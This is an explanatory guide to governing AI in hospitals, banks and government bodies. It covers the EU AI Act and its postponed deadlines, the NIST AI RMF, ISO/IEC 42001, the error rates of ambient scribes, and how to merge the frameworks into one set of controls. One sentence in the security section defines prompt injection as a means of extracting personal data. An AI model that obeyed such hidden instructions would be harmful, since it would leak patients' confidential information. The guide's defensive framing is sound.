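# Combining AI governance frameworks for use in hospitals, banks and government bodies

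## Why sensitive sectors find AI hard to adopt and govern

AI governance is the rules, working practices and technical tools by which an organisation decides which AI to use, checks how it performs and takes responsibility for the results. Hospitals, banks and government bodies find this harder than most organisations do. They must protect information that people gave them in confidence, attackers want that information, and few of their staff know much about AI. Health care, finance and government are constrained sectors, meaning fields where these three problems limit AI adoption.

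Organisations need governance to put ethics principles into practice. A hospital board can adopt a principle of fairness without changing anything about the software the hospital buys. Researchers call this the principle-practice gap. Regulation comes from a legislature or regulator, while governance is what the organisation does internally, partly to comply. Organisations vary greatly in how much of their governance they have to devise themselves. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), regulated industries had inherited their governance from outside, while service companies with no external regulator were developing their own as they went, and one of these companies' position was "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging".

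An organisation also cannot simply hand AI to the people who manage its other software. Ordinary IT management assumes that a central department buys and installs each program, and that the program will keep behaving the same way. AI that writes text does not fit these assumptions well. Staff can use it through a web browser without approval, and *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, links this "shadow AI" to data leaks, privacy violations and breaches of regulation. The output can also vary between runs, and a supplier can change the underlying model without the customer noticing.

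A governance framework is a law, standard or guide that sets out how an organisation should decide on, check and answer for its use of AI. A control is a specific action or safeguard that someone can check, such as testing a system on local data before use. Dozens of frameworks exist, but few have been tried in a working hospital, according to *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* (Freeman, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) classes policies, dashboards, committees and audit files as governance activity, which it says has value only when it improves the organisation's ability to see a problem, decide on it or correct it. A committee that discusses a faulty tool every month but cannot reach anyone with the power to switch it off adds very little.

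### A hospital and its scribe

A mid-sized hospital might have a competent IT department and a data protection officer, but nobody who specialises in AI. Its doctors might want an ambient scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the English pilot reported in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), clinicians typically asked for the patient's consent, switched on the recording, talked without typing, and then checked and corrected the draft.

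Ambient AI appeals to hospitals because it could save clinicians time. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026) reports that clinicians at McLeod Health, a system of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, spent 28.3% less time on each note during a three-month pilot. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the pilot had only 23 clinicians and no control group.

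The drafts, however, contain errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes, then had other AI reviewers try to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors concerned allergies or medication, and two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The percentage depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Across the standards the team tried, the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. No real patients took part, and the scribes had no access to a patient record, which an installed product often would have. Even so, the hospital cannot assume that a fluent note is correct.

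Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding AI law, the scribe company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. According to the Act's definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A bank that builds a credit model and runs it is both. Under the Act, providers are expected to pass knowledge to deployers. Its definition of "instructions for use", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers what a provider tells a deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use.

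The scribe is generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. Predictive AI uses data to estimate a score or category, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An agent uses software tools to carry out a series of actions. It might read the scribe's note, draft a referral, send it and book the appointment.

These differences matter because much of the established practice for checking AI was developed for predictive models. Simons and Broniatowski compared a predictive model that scores loan applications with a generative "copilot" that helps the human underwriter. They had a language model play four roles in a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the NIST AI RMF (the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) to three awkward situations. A language model then scored the 120 answers. The framework fitted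 the scoring model better because a scoring model has thresholds to set and results to validate, whereas the copilot's risk depends largely on how underwriters interpret its drafts and how much they rely on them. Simulated managers are weak evidence of how real ones would behave, and Simons and Broniatowski do not present the results as a prediction. But the same reasoning applies to the scribe, whose safety depends on a tired doctor reading the draft properly at the end of a clinic. Research on governing agents is still at an elementary stage, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

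### Confidentiality

Doctors, banks and tax offices are generally allowed to use the information people give them only for limited purposes. Many AI products run on the supplier's computers, so using one means passing that information to another company. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns hospitals that they may be unable to enforce their own privacy policies on systems hosted elsewhere.

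A lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio illustrates the kind of risk a board has to fear. Van Alstin reported in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* in November 2026 that the plaintiffs allege that recordings of consultations went to the scribe company's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents. The hospital strongly disputes this, and the court has not yet decided.

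The duty of confidentiality prevents some purchases and distorts others, because a cautious buyer may choose the product with the tidiest privacy documents over the one that writes the best notes. Without clear information, staff rely on assumptions. One clinician interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* presumed that any data an AI tool assesses is also used to train it. This is true of some products and contracts but not others, and a hospital without the relevant expertise has trouble telling its staff which.

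### Exposure to attack

Medical and financial records are worth stealing, and a hospital cannot close for a week to repair its computers. An AI scribe adds another supplier that holds patient data and, often, another connection to the patient record. It also creates an opening for prompt injection, a newer kind of attack in which someone hides instructions in material a language model will read, and the model follows them. NHS England mentions prompt injection as a way to extract personal data.

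Security can conflict with clinical safety. A stand-alone scribe on a doctor's phone has no direct path into the hospital's records, but the doctor must copy each note across by hand and can paste it into the wrong patient's file. NHS England treats integration with the record as essential, partly for that reason. But an attacker who compromises an integrated scribe may gain access to those records.

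Refusing the technology altogether also carries risks. When the English pilot began, many clinicians were already using unapproved scribes and pasting the results into patient records. Vendors across the market had encouraged this by offering clinicians free use before any official purchase. A hospital that delays its decision for a year may therefore spend that year with several scribes in use that it has not checked.

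### Limited understanding

Knowledge is short in three places, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Leaders often lack the knowledge to judge an AI proposal. In the survey behind *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, 72.3% of respondents named this lack of knowledge as a barrier in the health system. Enthusiastic staff then have to take the initiative. European hospital staff interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* described purchases that depended on one motivated doctor, who often lacked the time, technical expertise or procedural knowledge to complete the process. The executive who signs the contract has to rely on the doctor and the salesman, with no independent way to assess what they say.

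Staff may trust a tool too much or too little. Wibowo, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *Insights Into the Current and Future State of AI Adoption*, interviewed 31 people involved with health AI in seven Southeast Asian countries and heard both worries about over-reliance and reports of clinicians who did not trust the systems at all. Poor training may contribute to both problems, since *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review, links it to misuse and to resistance. A campaign to "build trust" in the scribe could therefore easily make matters worse. A doctor who trusts it too much may sign a note with the wrong dose, while one who distrusts it rewrites every draft and saves no time. The hospital needs staff to trust the tool only as much as its reliability warrants, which is possible only if somebody knows how reliable it is.

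Suppliers disclose little that would help hospitals evaluate AI products. The product comparison in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* had to rely on vendors' own reports and marketing material, because detailed information on what products approved for the European market can do is not public. In Japan, the package inserts examined in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* left out detailed validation conditions and any breakdown of results by patient group, though the manufacturers may have published more elsewhere. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three AI scribes they studied. Without one, a hospital cannot easily tell whether the scribe it is using is still the version it tested.

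### How the constraints feed one another

Suppose the hospital wants to know how well an AI scribe works with its own patients, many of whom speak English as a second language. The obvious test is to run real consultations through it, which means sending recordings to the supplier. Before doing so, the hospital should complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how the use of personal data could harm people and how the hospital will limit that harm. The assessment must cover what the product does with a recording, but NHS England says the "black-box nature" of bought-in AI products makes privacy assessments hard to carry out. The hospital therefore cannot share the recordings it needs to test the product, partly because it does not yet know enough about how the product works.

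Supplier secrecy adds to the difficulty. In cancer pathology, intellectual property restrictions and patient privacy clauses together make large-scale outside testing unfeasible, according to *AI-driven pathology in esophageal cancer*. Yet in a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, health professionals ranked the lack of reassurance about AI's performance in their own patient group as the biggest barrier.

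Governing AI is harder for organisations with less money. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. Well-resourced systems made these checks more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to supervise AI continually, though it found no proof that this shortage causes the other failures. Such hospitals can still appoint committees, but *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that formal structures can multiply while real control weakens, because the organisation depends on opaque external systems. This is a hypothesis, but a committee that approves a product it cannot examine would fit the pattern.

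Hospitals can compare AI products without using patient data. McLeod Health had no dedicated research infrastructure, so it wrote 15 scripts for common consultations, including difficult accents and interrupting relatives, and had its own staff and leaders play the patients. Four vendors recorded the scenes, and a panel of 25 ranked the resulting notes without knowing which product had produced each one. McLeod chose the product that came second on note quality because doctors and technical staff preferred its wider functions.

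### A hospital, a bank and a government agency

| | What it holds | Whom it answers to | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Diagnoses, prescriptions, recorded conversations | Patients, health and data protection regulators, courts | Wrong treatment, a negligence claim |
| Bank | Income, debts, transactions | Financial regulators, customers, shareholders | An unfair refusal of credit, a discrimination claim, bad loans |
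| Government agency | Tax, benefit, police or immigration files, sometimes state secrets | Ministers, legislators, auditors, courts | Loss of a benefit or a legal right, a breach of national security |

Sectors also differ in how errors come to light and what people can do about them. A borrower learns of a rejection immediately and can demand reasons, so the bank needs a system whose decisions it can explain. A false allergy in a medical note may go unnoticed for years until someone relies on it to prescribe. Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. A person who loses a government benefit can appeal but cannot switch to another agency.

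Banks and defence bodies tend to start with firmer rules. One bank interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* required all its AI to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who oversees the system's work. In a defence setting, export regulations determined which computing infrastructure could be used. English hospitals are in a more awkward position with AI scribes. They have detailed national guidance, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 such products were in use and that none came under medical device regulation. Healthwatch England, the body that speaks for patients, had found them getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

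### The decisions the hospital faces

NHS England published the third version of its guidance in July 2026. It gives a fair idea of how much work stands between wanting a scribe and using one safely. The hospital has to decide:

- who will lead the work, including a clinical safety officer to identify what could go wrong for patients;
- which laws and standards apply, and whether this product counts as a medical device;
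- what the supplier may do with recordings, where it will store them and for how long;
- whether the scribe should write into the electronic record or stand alone, and how to secure it either way;
- how to compare products, and what a pilot would have to show (NHS England allows pilots four months at most);
- what clinicians must check before they approve a note, and how to train them;
- which errors to monitor after launch, and who may switch the scribe off;
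- how to divide liability with the supplier in the contract.

The contract can reduce the last of these but cannot remove it. The hospital can still face a claim if no other party clearly bears the liability, or if the supplier lacks the cover to pay, because under English law a hospital cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient.

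## Working out which frameworks apply

A hospital looking for guidance on AI will find far more than it can use. It can shorten the pile by asking who could enforce each document against it, and from what date. The answer depends on where the hospital works, what part it plays in each system, who regulates it and what it has signed. A compliance officer with no background in AI can do most of this work, in the following order:

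1. List the jurisdictions, counting the places where people use the AI's output as well as those where the organisation has premises. The EU AI Act covers deployers in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American hospital that uses AI to read scans for a clinic in Dublin should put the EU on its list.
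2. Record the organisation's role for each system separately. A hospital that only deploys its scribe may also be the provider of a sepsis alert that its own data team built.
3. Identify the sector regulators, such as those for medical devices, patient data or banking. A government agency may have to follow its own government's rules on buying and using AI.
4. Read the contracts. Insurers, funders and large customers can demand compliance with a framework that no law requires. If a bank buys only from suppliers with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI across an organisation, those suppliers have to treat the standard as compulsory.
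5. Sort the results into law that already applies, law with a future start date, contractual demands and voluntary guidance.

A hospital that doesn't separate binding frameworks from voluntary ones may spend a year on a voluntary certificate while neglecting a legal duty. Three general frameworks appear on most lists, and they differ greatly in legal force.

### The EU AI Act and its tiers of risk

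The EU AI Act became law in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

The Act attaches duties to a system according to its purpose. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) distinguishes four tiers. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties on others, such as chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, and leaves the rest unregulated. Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the language model that a scribe runs on, have separate duties, which a hospital does not take on merely by using the scribe.

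Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as judging people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits or ranking emergency patients by urgency. A provider can still conclude that such a system poses no significant risk. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, and the authorities can ask to see it.

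Other AI is high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the one on medical devices. AI falls into this group if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

An ambient scribe that only transcribes consultations and drafts notes is probably not high-risk. Annex III does not mention clinical notes, and software is generally not a medical device unless its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The scribe's errors can still injure a patient, so a hospital should not treat a low legal risk tier as evidence that the tool is safe.

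A product's classification can also change after purchase. If the supplier adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the product is likely to become a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make it high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, but the definition still covers AI whose failure would endanger health. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule just by describing its product as a time-saver.

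### Duties of providers and deployers

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system, and the provider has to meet them.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example: an emergency triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Look for patients whom the tool ranks as less urgent than they are |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and check them for bias | Include older patients and people with unusual symptoms |
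| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it current | Describe the design and test results for regulators |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Let investigators trace a wrong ranking |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions and information | State the tool's accuracy and known weak points |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let a nurse override a ranking or stop the tool |
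| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cope with missing vital signs and resist tampering |

The deployer has a shorter list of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* gives in full. A hospital with a high-risk triage tool would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It would have to check that any input data under its control are relevant and representative, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It would also have to tell affected staff about the tool before introducing it, and tell patients that it helps to make decisions about them.

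If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law automatically satisfies the Act's monitoring duty. When the Act requires a system to be registered, public authorities have an extra duty to check that it appears in an EU database, and they may not use it if it does not.

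Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most Annex III systems. The Omnibus lets them reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, this happens when a deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that reworked its scribe to rank emergency patients could take on all the duties in the table.

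The Omnibus requires the original provider to help in this situation by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and by giving access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital should check for such a clause before it adapts the product.

Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Fines for breaching the deployer's duties can reach €15 million or 3%, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*. In each case, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital needs to check national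 law.

Mills reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system of certain high-risk types. A large bank could absorb that easily, but a small supplier with several products might pass the cost on to hospitals or leave the market.

### The postponed timetable

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus bears the date 8 July 2026, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. A compliance plan that still gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems is therefore out of date. The main dates are now:

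- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions and the duty to support staff's AI literacy began to apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules began, including the transparency duties in Article 50.
- 2 December 2026: a ban began on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
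- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The postponement covers deployers as well as providers. It does not cover the transparency duties, which the Commission has enforced since August 2026, but these require little of a hospital using an AI scribe. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the duty to add technical markings to AI-generated content falls mainly on providers. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human had editorial control. A note in a patient's record is not a deepfake or a publication of this kind.

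A supplier that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that has never had to satisfy Articles 9 to 15. The hospital can ask in the contract for the documentation those articles require, and it should ask the supplier whether replacing the underlying AI model would count as a significant change.

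The European Union justifies the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities. The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have now produced one such standard, on quality management for providers, and the European Parliament's briefing lists the rest as still under development in October 2026.

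Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The criticism is fair for the core requirements, since Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged. More may change for medical devices, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the Act's own requirements can be reduced. A hospital planning for 2028 can therefore be more certain of the date than of its final duties.

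### The NIST AI RMF

No regulator can fine an organisation simply for ignoring the NIST AI RMF. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) presents it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and in any sector. Its core consists of four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible. This function runs through all the others.
- Map: describe the setting and what could go wrong. For a scribe, that includes which clinics will use it and which patients have accents it may mishear.
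- Measure: test and track the risks, for example by counting medication errors in draft notes.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and stop using the system if necessary.

The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should work correctly and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and treat people fairly. Users should be able to understand its outputs, and the organisations behind it should be transparent and accountable. These aims can conflict. Keeping recordings of consultations helps a hospital investigate a disputed note, but attackers could steal these intimate conversations. The framework does not set a maximum error rate or specify which characteristic should take priority.

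The generative AI profile will help the scribe's buyers more directly. NIST released it on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile applies the framework to AI that produces new content, and it suggests actions for 12 risks. The risks most relevant to a scribe are confident but false output, leaks of personal data, excessive trust by users and weaknesses in components from other companies. The profile partly fills the gap that Simons and Broniatowski found when they applied the general framework to a copilot.

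NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework but has not listed a new draft. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how this will affect the framework's material on fairness. A hospital should record which version it has used and keep testing for bias whatever the new text contains, because discrimination law applies regardless of NIST's framework. In April 2026 NIST also published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes hospitals and banks.

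Laws can give voluntary guidance legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to an organisation that discovers its own violation through internal review, if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A hospital there therefore has a legal reason to record how it used the profile.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but an organisation can pay an independent body to certify that it conforms. The standard concerns the management of AI across the organisation, and ISO (2023) describes its method as Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle familiar from other management standards. A hospital would:

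- plan, by choosing which activities to cover, setting an AI policy and assessing risks and impacts;
- do, by putting the planned controls into operation and training staff;
- check, through monitoring, internal audits and reviews by senior management;
- act, by correcting faults and improving the system.

The mandatory requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. They share their structure with ISO's standards on information security and quality, so a hospital that is already certified to one of those standards can extend its existing audits and document controls.

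Annex A adds 38 reference controls in nine areas: policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation chooses the controls that apply and explains any exclusions in a Statement of Applicability.

An organisation seeking ISO 42001 certification must also declare its role, which affects what auditors look for. In *ISO 42001*, Gierl (2026), an auditor at the assessment firm Schellman, expects auditors to first ask organisations that use other companies' AI for evidence of human oversight, such as records of staff overriding the AI. These organisations' supplier contracts often lack audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents, or terms for ending the contract and getting data back. A hospital can fix those contracts without seeking a certificate.

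ISO 42001 certification has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the auditor first spends a day or two reviewing the design of the management system and its documents. In the second stage, the auditor uses interviews, observation and evidence to test whether the system works. Further audits follow in the second and third years, according to CertPro's *ISO 42001 AI Management System*.

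ISO (2025) has also set requirements for the certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006. The standard bars a certifier from selling its certification clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk (NABCB, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006*, 2026). This reduces a conflict of interest, although the client still chooses and pays its certifier.

A certificate is reasonable evidence that an organisation had a working system for managing AI when the auditor visited, but weak evidence about any single product. The introduction to ISO (2023) claims only that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". A certified company may still sell an AI scribe that records physical examinations that never took place. The certificate may also cover only one part of the company, so the hospital should ask for its exact scope and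 for the Statement of Applicability.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act demands. This is easy to miss because the European standards body CEN approved the text of ISO (2023) unchanged as a European standard in March 2026.

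EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A hospital buying a high-risk AI product should therefore ask the supplier about EN 18286, but has little reason to adopt the standard itself unless it is also a provider.

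### Shared values and Singapore's approach

These instruments build on international agreements about what AI should respect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under these principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, be transparent and secure, and have someone accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding, but other instruments draw on them. NIST, for example, adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's.

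The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it. It covers AI used by public authorities and by private organisations acting for them, and states have some choice in how they address other private uses. Both instruments will reach a hospital through national law and guidance, and the hospital does not need a separate compliance project for either.

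Singapore has no general AI statute. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority has published voluntary governance frameworks for AI in 2019, generative AI in 2024 and agents in January 2026. The agent framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Existing privacy and sector laws still apply. This approach lets the government respond quickly to new technology, but someone harmed by an organisation that ignored the guidance must rely on another law. A European or American hospital can also use the agent framework if its AI scribe begins sending referrals or booking appointments.

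### The hospital's two lists

Suppose the hospital wants a scribe that only records consultations and drafts notes. If it is in the EU, its list would be:

- Law that applies now: the General Data Protection Regulation and national rules on medical confidentiality; the EU AI Act's prohibitions and its AI literacy duty; and medical device law, if the supplier intends the scribe for a medical purpose.
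- Law with a future date: the deployer's duties in Article 26, from 2 August 2028 if the scribe is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or from 2 December 2027 if someone gives it a use in Annex III.
- Contractual demands: the supplier's terms of use and any conditions from insurers or funders.
- Voluntary guidance: NIST's generative AI profile for identifying the scribe's risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide to managing AI across the hospital.

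The United States has no general federal AI statute, so an American hospital's list draws more on health law and state law:

- Law that applies now: the federal health privacy law, HIPAA; federal law against discrimination in health care; state laws on recording conversations and on telling patients about AI; and the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, if the scribe's functions make it a medical device.
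- Law with a future date: any state AI law that has passed but not yet taken effect, and the EU AI Act's high-risk duties if people in the EU will use the output of a high-risk system.
- Contractual demands: the privacy agreement that HIPAA requires with the supplier, and any conditions from insurers or business partners.
- Voluntary guidance: the NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile as the main working framework, with ISO/IEC 42001 certification only if a partner asks for it or the hospital wants an outside audit.

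## Merging the frameworks into one set of controls

The documents on the hospital's list overlap heavily. For example, the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 all cover testing, so an organisation that takes them one at a time can end up with three testing policies for the same product. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes how this happens when the security team pursues ISO certification, the engineers adopt NIST's framework and the lawyers read the Act separately, with each group keeping its own list of AI systems and risks.

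A hospital with few staff to spare can instead write one control that covers what all three documents require. To do that, it needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another.

### What health care frameworks have in common

Early research on AI governance gave organisations little to merge. Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 61 studies published up to 2023. Only five covered who should govern AI, what they should govern, at what stage and how. Nine concentrated on ethical principles, rules or guidelines. A principle such as fairness is hard to put in a crosswalk because it gives an auditor nothing to check.

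Health care now has frameworks with more procedure in them. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched eight academic databases for work published since November 2014 and retrieved 10,175 records. After screening these and searching websites and reference lists, they had 19 frameworks. Eight were for single organisations, three for local health systems, five for countries and three for international use. They recorded which processes each framework treated as part of governance:

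| Process | Frameworks that include it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Validation or evaluation | 18 |
| Data governance | 17 |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 |
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 |
| Integration into clinical work | 9 |

Most of the frameworks also covered ethical principles (17), education and training (14), standards and regulations (13) and communication (12). All 19 called for people from several disciplines to take part in governance. A hospital can use these counts as a rough check for gaps in its own controls. Monitoring, for example, appeared in 16 of the 19 frameworks.

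But the frameworks overlap more in their headings than in their content. Data governance appears in 17 of them, yet only 14 deal with data security, 11 with consent and six with data quality. Fourteen call for identifying the need an AI tool should meet, but none gives a method for doing so. The frameworks also divide responsibilities so differently that Alami and colleagues could not combine them into one account of who should do what.

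They also rated each framework from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality, using an adapted version of a tool for appraising health system guidance. Seventeen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or less on implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers, resources, sustainability and transfer to other settings. The exceptions were two American frameworks for single organisations, both from 2022. The one by Liao and colleagues scored 6, and the one by Daye and colleagues scored 4.

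Overall quality was a poor guide to implementability. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance had the best overall score, 77%, but scored 2 for implementability. Daye and colleagues' framework fell into the lowest third overall. A hospital that picked the top-rated document would get a well-researched account of the issues but very little help with staffing or cost.

These scores measure what each document explains, not how hospitals fared when they used it. Some of the ratings required judgement, and the search covered only four languages and found mostly work from rich countries. Even so, small changes in scoring would not overturn a result as lopsided as 17 out of 19. Alami and colleagues combined the 19 frameworks into one model, but they present it as a basis for further research, not as something a hospital could put into use, so a hospital will have to merge the frameworks itself.

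### Eight areas for sorting the duties

It helps to start by sorting the frameworks' requirements into a short list of areas. Dhiman proposes eight areas that the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 share. The last column of the table below applies them to the scribe.

| Area | Where it appears | Example for the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Act, Article 17; NIST, Govern; ISO, clauses 4 and 5 | Name the executive who answers for it |
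| Risk and impact assessment | Act, Article 9; NIST, Map and Measure; ISO, clause 6.1 | Record which patients a wrong note could harm |
| Data governance and quality | Act, Article 10; NIST, Map and Measure; ISO, Annex A | Limit what the supplier may do with recordings |
| Transparency and records | Act, Articles 11–13 and 50; NIST, transparency characteristic; ISO, documented information | Keep the supplier's instructions and version history |
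| Human oversight | Act, Article 14; NIST, Govern; ISO, Annex A | Require a clinician to approve each note |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Act, Article 15; NIST, validity, safety and security characteristics; ISO, Annex A | Test the drafts before use |
| Monitoring after launch | Act, Articles 72 and 73; NIST, Manage; ISO, clauses 9 and 10 | Count serious corrections and report incidents |
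| Suppliers and general-purpose AI | Act, duties on model developers and supply chains; NIST, generative AI profile; ISO, Annex A | Secure the right to test evidence in the contract |

The taxonomy is a conceptual proposal by one technical program manager, and nobody has tested it in the field. Dhiman intended it for large organisations that run on cloud services, with central security teams and a lot of automation, which doesn't describe most hospitals. The areas are probably sound. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) divides the same three instruments into eight similar areas for transport systems such as smart road junctions, but this is only mild support because Dhiman knew that work.

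A hospital should add two areas to the eight: identifying the need and fitting the tool into clinical work. Both appear in Alami and colleagues' list. An AI scribe could satisfy every row of the table and still be useless in a clinic where doctors already dictate their notes to a typist.

### Building the crosswalk

Butt and colleagues have published an unusually detailed method. They split the three instruments into 154 single duties and sorted these into 12 controls. A hospital can follow much the same steps in a spreadsheet:

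1. Split each requirement into single duties. Give each duty its own row, with its source and a note of what would prove that someone had carried it out.
2. Set aside duties that the hospital cannot carry out. Some belong to regulators or certifiers. Others belong to the supplier, and the hospital can turn these into questions to ask before it buys.
3. Label each remaining duty with its area, the person who must act and the stage at which they must do it.
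4. Group the duties that require the same action on the same thing.
5. Write one control for each group, in words that let a checker answer yes or no.
6. Link the control back to every source it came from and forward to the evidence that proves it.

Grouping the duties requires most of the judgement. Butt and colleagues compare each pair of duties using three tests they call intent, evidence and strictness.

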